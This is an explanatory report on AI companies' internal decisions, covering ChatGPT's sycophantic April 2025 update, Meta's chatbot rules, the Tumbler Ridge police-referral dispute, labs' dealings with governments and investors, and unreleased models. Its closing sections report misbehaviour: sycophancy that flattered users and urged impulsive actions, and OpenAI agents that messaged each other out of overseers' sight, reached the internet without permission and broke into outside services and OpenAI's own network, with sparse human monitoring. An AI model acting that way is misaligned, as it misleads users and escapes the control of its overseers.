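OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 24 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

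The fault came from training. OpenAI improves a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each source of scores is called a "reward signal", and engineers choose its weight. For this update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

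Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, with generally good results. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Experienced staff then talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and the company tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test.

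An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways, so a large difference in behaviour probably comes from the product. Suppose 10,000 people get the old version and 10,000 get the new one. If 5,000 of the first group and 5,200 of the second come back the next day, the company can be fairly confident that the new version brings people back more often, though the test doesn't show why.

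OpenAI's tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the decision for the *New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that test users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But according to a member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, the team thought HH seemed off because it was too prone to prolonging the conversation and validating users in extravagant language.

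In its account, OpenAI agrees that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". The company had to choose between their impression and the test results, and it released the update because users had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true, since OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and a Slack discussion is not a formal test result. But the employees describe a team that had identified the problem, which goes further than OpenAI's account of a team that had only sensed it. The dates and wording of the Slack messages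 would help settle this.

OpenAI also said less about return visits. It listed "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but explained the launch by saying users liked the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The A/B test result had an obvious advantage in the decision because it was a number, and OpenAI had no rule for how much a tester's unease should count against one. But the test was a poor check in this case. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well at both stages. The expert testers were judging it by another standard. In general, it is still reasonable to trust users' clear preference over a small team's, since the team has its own tastes and a company that followed them instead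 would often be wrong.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced". But Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, from late March. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The restored version remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

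OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### What a return visit measures

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than how many people used the results. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

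OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". They often do show this, since people return to a tool that solves their problems, and a company that ignored return visits would know little about whether its product worked. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the company can't distinguish the two reasons from the return rate alone.

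In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, an extra visit is an unreliable sign that the user is better off.

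Rare harms are especially hard to find in a small test. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000, that would be seven people. If a new version raised the number to ten, the difference could easily be due to chance. Among 800 million weekly users, the same increase would be from 560,000 people to 800,000. When OpenAI tested HH, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it would probably have missed even a large increase.

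The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so these cases are mainly evidence about the versions before and after it. The cases also do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

OpenAI kept using growth as a goal after it had made the model safer. Researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue growth and safety together, but a target like this gives staff a reason to prefer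 whichever version brings people back most often, which in April had been HH.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Journalists had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that it had obtained an internal Meta document that allowed such conversations, so Meta could no longer call them malfunctions. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out for staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. Global News republished the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

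The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other sections allowed arguments that demeaned people because of their race, and false content if the chatbot acknowledged that it was untrue. According to the document, the answers it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

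According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently, and said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. Meta declined to share the new version.

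So many departments approved the standards that a simple error seems unlikely. The standards also drew a distinction at the age of 13, so somebody had evidently thought about what a chatbot could say to children of different ages and written down an answer. Meta disowned that answer once a reporter asked about it. The people who signed off on such a long document may not have read every example, though, and Meta may well have also had a general policy against sexualising children.

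Much less is known about any argument behind the rules. Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told his team to make the chatbots as engaging as possible, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. That would suggest a motive for permissive rules, but it does not show that he knew of the passages about children. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US senator Hawley (2025) asked for every draft of the standards and for records of who had approved them and how long they had applied. Those records could show whether a lawyer or engineer had tried to remove the passages before Reuters contacted Meta.

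The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the internal document's contents "grim", but said that such documents are among the best descriptions of how to expect a company's AI to behave.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

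On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at a secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had discussed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the *Journal*'s report. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations for human review, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

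OpenAI said that it referred users to the police only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). It had found no credible or imminent planning. An attack eight months away was not literally imminent, so the managers may have applied the rule correctly. But the rule was poorly suited to a person who might prepare for months. Whether the threat was credible is harder to judge without reading the conversations.

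There is a serious case for a high threshold. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, stressed the privacy of the great majority of people who use ChatGPT responsibly. Even if only one in 100,000 of 800 million users wrote something that alarmed a reviewer, that would be 8,000 people, and hardly any of them would attack anyone. A mistaken report could send armed officers to the home of a novelist or someone who is ill. It might also discourage people from describing violent thoughts when they need help.

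According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that some staff wanted to refer more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) also resisted reporting more users as the answer and called for the companies to be more open instead.

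Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the kind of confidentiality that therapy has. Ryan Calo, a law professor, replied that this protection does not necessarily hold when a patient is about to harm someone, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations* (2026). In December 2026, OpenAI told a court that it did not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn.

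Privacy is a weaker argument in this case than in general, because OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's conversations and considered them serious enough to ban her. The remaining question was whether to tell the police. The ban did little to protect anyone, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the police released her name.

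After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the country's police and to get better at detecting banned users who come back. It had also loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, which now allow for the possibility that a dangerous user will not mention a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behaviour experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account under the new rules, it would refer it to the police.

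O’Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If OpenAI changed the rules before the attack, it could have applied them to accounts it had already flagged, including this one. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. Canada's AI minister later said that OpenAI would review its old cases under the new standards, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

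### Who rejected the recommendation?

People who were at the school filed 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman on 2 September 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled it. The plaintiffs believe that Chris Lehane, who led that team, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

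Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played a part. If he is right, the most damaging part of the plaintiffs' account is wrong. But in his published statements he does not say who made the decision, or deny that some investigators wanted to call the police.

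British Columbia also sued, alleging that Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relied on whistleblowers who had spoken to the *Journal*, so the suit adds little evidence. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

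In early December a California judge ordered the release of the conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that Van Rootselaar kept asking for things the company prohibited. It matters a good deal how many refusals came before the June 2025 review, because staff could have considered only those.

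### Who decided, and by what measure

| | ChatGPT update | Meta's standards | Tumbler Ridge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who raised the concern** | Expert testers, including the Model Behavior team | Reuters; no internal objection is known | Some of the dozen or so employees who discussed the account |
| **Who decided** | OpenAI, which has not named the person responsible | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | Senior managers, whose identity is disputed |
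| **Measure** | Users' preferences and return visits | Written examples of acceptable answers | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm |
| **Public record** | OpenAI's explanation and employees' interviews | Reuters' description of the leaked text | Press reports, OpenAI's letter and court filings |

In both OpenAI cases, the worried employees could advise but not decide, and the company asked for evidence they did not have. The testers had an impression, but OpenAI based the launch decision on numbers. The employees who wanted to call the police had disturbing messages, but the rule required evidence of an imminent plan. OpenAI later relaxed both standards, agreeing that a qualitative warning could block a launch and that a threat could justify a police referral without a stated target or date. In effect, OpenAI admitted that it had been asking for too much proof.

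Outsiders hear about a warning mainly when the company ignored it and something went wrong. They seldom learn of false alarms or of warnings that managers accepted, so the reported cases do not show that employees who raise alarms are usually right.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI ended more favourably for the cautious side. In 2020 staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Other employees replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. In 2025 it announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm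 to users had been foreseen.

Some mistakes also come to light faster than others. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started flattering users, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Parents had no access to Meta's standards, which stayed in force until a reporter asked about them. OpenAI's decision not to call the Canadian police had no visible result for eight months. In a case like that, a company can learn from its mistake in time only if it reviews old decisions, which requires a record of who made them and why. The plaintiffs could obtain any such record OpenAI has for June 2025 in discovery if their lawsuits survive the motion to dismiss.

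## How do labs choose governments and investors to deal with?

The OpenAI employees who argued over the Tumbler Ridge account were deciding whether to tell one government about one user. Executives make larger decisions about which governments may use a lab's models and for what purposes, and which governments may own part of the company. Leaked messages and insiders' accounts show how the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI defended such decisions to their staff.

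### Anthropic and Gulf money

In July 2025 the magazine WIRED obtained a Slack message to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, even though this would probably enrich "dictators". A year earlier the company had refused Saudi money on national security grounds (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*).

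Amodei's argument had five steps:

1. The Middle East has a huge amount of capital to invest, "easily $100B or more".
2. Without it, Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".
3. The harm is real but tolerable. Amodei called it "a real downside", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.
4. Anthropic can take the money without giving up control. It would accept only "purely financial" investment and would not build data centres in the region, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware.
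5. Anthropic cannot fix the problem alone. Its competitors were already "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East", the United States had failed to stop them, and holding back put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

The argument also depends on the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Most of his readers probably accepted this, since they worked there. Without it, the first two steps show only that the money would be useful. The fifth step resembles the reasoning Anthropic gave seven months later for dropping its promise to pause.

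Amodei himself doubted the fourth step. He wrote that investors who might join future rounds would have "some soft power", and worried that the largest investments might be hard to get "without agreeing to some of these other things". He still favoured selling AI services in the region. Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* quotes him calling this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

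In public, Amodei had put the emphasis elsewhere. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argued that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The memo does not flatly contradict this, because a shareholder with no control does not set the terms. But refusing to build data centres addresses the first danger much better than the second, because a government that profits from Anthropic's growth can spend the money on repression at home.

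In its public reply, Anthropic defended selling to the Middle East, which Amodei had told staff was the easy part, but did not mention the harder issue of investment. A spokesperson told Benzinga that the company believed in "sharing the benefits of AI" and served the region commercially (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It*).

Anthropic then took investment from Gulf state-backed funds, as the memo had proposed. In September 2025 it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). In February 2026 it announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, had co-led a $30 billion round. MGX invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, which also owns stakes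 in OpenAI and xAI, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports.

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasts these investments with a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper did not mention that one such government owned part of the company. The article describes research linking Sheikh Tahnoon to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. It also quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor who thinks the investment makes Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look cynical. Anthropic declined to comment.

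The Intercept concedes that the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited. Anthropic had named MGX as an investor in its own announcement, but the public learned only from the leak that Amodei expected the money to give investors some influence.

The second step, the competitive need, remains the hardest to check. Amodei had claimed only that doing without the Gulf states would be much harder. Anthropic could presumably have raised a great deal without them, since dozens of investors joined the February round, including large American funds. How much harder it would have been depends on the terms the other investors would have demanded.

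### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's next dispute was with the US government. The company supplied its model, Claude, to the Department of Defense, but would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The department wanted fewer restrictions.

The disagreement was partly about who should set the limits. A military can reasonably object to a supplier having a say in its operations, because elected officials and courts already decide what is lawful. Semafor quotes another objection, that the model's "policy bias" might affect weapons that contractors designed with it. Anthropic's position makes most sense where the law is permissive. US agencies can often buy data about Americans, such as location records, without a warrant, and an AI model could analyse far more of it than staff could. A contract that allows any lawful use might allow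 this analysis. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had wanted to delete a phrase about "bulk acquired data", according to RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* (2026), a blog post that takes his side.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon said it planned to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from military work. OpenAI meanwhile announced a deal to do classified work for the Pentagon. That day Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. The Information obtained the memo and published it on 4 March.

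In the memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. TechRadar's *Straight up lies* reports that he questioned the arrangement's reliance on "all lawful use" and a technical "safety layer", and said OpenAI cared more about "placating employees" than preventing abuse. He accused Altman of falsely "presenting himself as a peacemaker and dealmaker", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*.

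Amodei also gave staff political reasons for the government's hostility. He wrote that Anthropic had supported AI regulation, spoken frankly about job losses, kept to its limits and not given "dictator-style praise to Trump". Futurism adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee, and that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The donations are facts, but Amodei was inferring the administration's motives from outside. Officials could have disliked Anthropic's politics and also sincerely objected to its terms.

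In public, Amodei had stayed calm, even when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him a "liar" with a "God-complex". He spoke differently to staff about other people's motives, but his position on the limits was the same in public and in private. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises an essay he had published in January, which argued that democracies should not use AI in ways that made them more like their autocratic adversaries.

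Amodei apologised on 5 March for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. He also confirmed that the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company later challenged in court.

He had strong reasons to apologise whether or not he had changed his mind. Investors wanted him to calm the dispute, and he was trying to reopen talks with the Pentagon. Semafor's sources said the White House had been looking for a compromise until the memo infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out their threat. But officials had made that threat before the memo leaked, so the leak cannot be the whole explanation.

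### What Altman said about OpenAI's contract

Altman publicly backed Anthropic's limits before OpenAI announced its deal. Altman was negotiating with the Pentagon for the same work at the time, according to Andrew Marantz, who discussed his and Ronan Farrow's *New Yorker* article on Altman in the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

Altman's statement is compatible with his negotiations if he was seeking a contract with the same limits, and companies rarely negotiate in public. But readers of the statement would have thought he was Anthropic's ally, and would surely have wanted to know that he was also trying to replace it.

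Users heavily criticized OpenAI's deal. Altman then conceded that it had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI renegotiated some of the terms, as Nolan notes. He made the concession in a message to staff that he also posted publicly. OpenAI is unlikely to have reopened an agreement it thought clear and sufficient, so the quick revision gives some support to Amodei's criticism of the original contract, but not to his claim that Altman had lied about it.

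At a staff meeting in early March, Altman told employees that the government would make operational decisions and that they did not get to weigh in on particular military actions, according to CNBC. In public, OpenAI had stressed the safeguards around its models. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a safeguard can block certain kinds of request without giving the company any say over which targets the military attacks. But an employee who heard only the public description might have overestimated OpenAI's control.

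### OpenAI's "countries plan"

OpenAI was already arguing about which governments to deal with in 2017, when it was a small nonprofit with little to sell them. That autumn Page Hedley, its ethics and policy adviser, gave the leadership a presentation on how to avoid an arms race over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, to cooperate.

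*The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Brockman proposed enriching OpenAI by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Insiders called it the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it to the magazine as "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side protects itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, every government might prefer that nobody paid for AGI, but each would pay for fear that a rival would get it first.

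A junior researcher who attended a meeting about the plan recalled thinking it was "completely fucking insane". Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* quotes Hedley's summary of the premise, which was that OpenAI was discussing perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented and asking, "what if we sold it to Putin?" *The New Yorker*, which reviewed documents from the time, reported that the plan was popular with executives and that they dropped it after employees talked about quitting.

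OpenAI called this account "ridiculous". It said people had only "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. According to Marantz, OpenAI also said it had discussed giving the technology to governments, not selling it.

A separate account supports parts of both versions. In a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin report that Brockman wanted to sell AGI to governments. When Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020, asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Preserving a balance of power is a more respectable aim than starting a bidding war. They also say the idea circulated only "briefly". But Amodei found it close to treason and considered resigning, so at least one senior employee took it seriously.

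Some of the sources are connected to one another or to OpenAI's competitors. Amodei runs Anthropic, where Clark also works. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, described a planned bidding war between the United States, China and Russia in a podcast that year, but he said he had heard about it from others, according to Al-Sibai. The documents *The New Yorker* reviewed are better evidence, though readers cannot examine them.

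In all of these accounts, OpenAI's leaders discussed offering AGI to rival governments. The accounts differ on how far the idea got, perhaps partly because "serious" can mean different things. OpenAI had no AGI to sell, and none of the accounts describes an approach to China or Russia, but an idea can still be serious inside a company if executives like it and staff believe they must threaten to leave to stop it.

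Altman did use international rivalry to seek money from the US government. *The New Yorker* reported that, beginning in 2017, he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Asking one's own government for money is far more ordinary than auctioning AGI to several governments, but both pitches relied on fear of a rival.

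### Messages written to persuade

Amodei wrote his two memos to persuade employees, so they may not show what he really thought, although they are often quoted as if they did. In the Gulf memo, he was clearly also thinking about how the decision would look to outsiders. He warned staff of a "comms headache" and complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". The insult suggests he was not writing for publication.

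Amodei's admissions in the Gulf memo deserve some weight because they were embarrassing, but they also made the rest of his case more persuasive. Many employees had joined Anthropic for its principles and would have raised the problem of dictators themselves if he hadn't. The memo is therefore good evidence that he had decided to seek the money and knew the main objections. It is weaker evidence that competition left him little choice, because that was the claim he most needed staff to believe.

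The Pentagon memo also had an obvious use inside Anthropic. The company had just lost a major customer, and Amodei gave employees a reason to be proud of the loss. He accused Altman of placating OpenAI's staff, but his own memo could reassure Anthropic's. It also matched what he had been saying for months. Hagey and Jin report that he had likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, and that insiders knew Anthropic's brand strategy as the "healthy alternative". This history makes the memo look less like a momentary outburst than his apology implied, and it makes him hard to rely on as a neutral judge of OpenAI's contract.

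Leaders argue hard with their staff because the staff can leave. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Altman "always" gave more weight to the prospect of losing employees than to the objection that the countries plan might cause a war between great powers.

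## What has been reported about unreleased models?

In 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about unreleased models. Outsiders learned about those models from an unsecured website, a series of break-ins at other organisations, and anonymous staff.

### How labs use models before release

A lab's employees can put a new model to work well before any outsider tests it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on internal AI use. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents, or models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that an agent did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.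 OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures do not separate released models from unreleased ones.

People check very little of this work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a model with hidden faults could help train or test its successor and pass the faults on without anyone noticing. Readers of system cards might not find out if this happened, because the cards do not explain how a company uses AI in its own research.

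In interviews conducted in August and September 2025, 17 of 25 AI researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four had left them. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that could do AI research, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected labs to release them.

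The most common reason interviewees gave for withholding a model was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten also mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a lab can either sell to customers or use for its own research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But the need for revenue and investors, which pushes labs to release models, also came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder thought people overestimated the chance that labs would keep models secret, because holding back a model is expensive and labs have to raise billions of dollars every year.

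The sample was small and probably skewed. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the study recruited some of them because they had published on AI that improves itself.

### The Mythos drafts

On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* told Anthropic that the public could search a store of its unpublished files. The store held close to 3,000 files, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Most were discarded images and logos for the company's blog, but one was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the files separately.

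In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". It also wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and could lead to attacks that outpaced defenders, so it planned to give the model first to organisations that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

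Anthropic closed the store and blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software, which made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. It confirmed that it had trained the model and was testing it with a small group of customers. It described the files as early drafts, and the documents support this. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports two versions of the post that differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other.

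The files contained a release plan but no record of any argument about it. Anthropic had written the draft post for publication, so its praise of the model was partly marketing, but later events mostly supported that praise. In April Anthropic gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software, much as the draft had proposed. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

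Within days of the Mythos leak, Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Neither leak included a model, but two such mistakes in a week were embarrassing for a company that was warning others about their security.

### When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible for July's attack on Hugging Face. Its first statement, on 21 July, did not make this clear and blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype for internal use only. It had a reason to clarify this, since it was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account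 during model testing* (2026).

OpenAI set out the dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team began dealing with a related problem, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the messages were. The company repaired the affected system and resumed its tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the two events. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July.

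OpenAI therefore disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, which is quick by the standards of corporate security. But that discovery came about eight weeks after the first known sign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

On 28 July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, revealed that the agents had also broken into one of its customers' systems. The same day OpenAI wrote that the agents had used accounts on four outside services during the attack, and a few more in other tests, but it did not name the services. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August and contained many new details, including how agents had broken into the company's own network, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network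 Was Hacked* (2026).

OpenAI also invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the terms. The investigators had a few days at its offices and covered roughly the week of the attack. Their review left out a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups depend on the labs for access and have reason to stay on good terms with them. But no US law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate, and METR and Redwood published their own findings.

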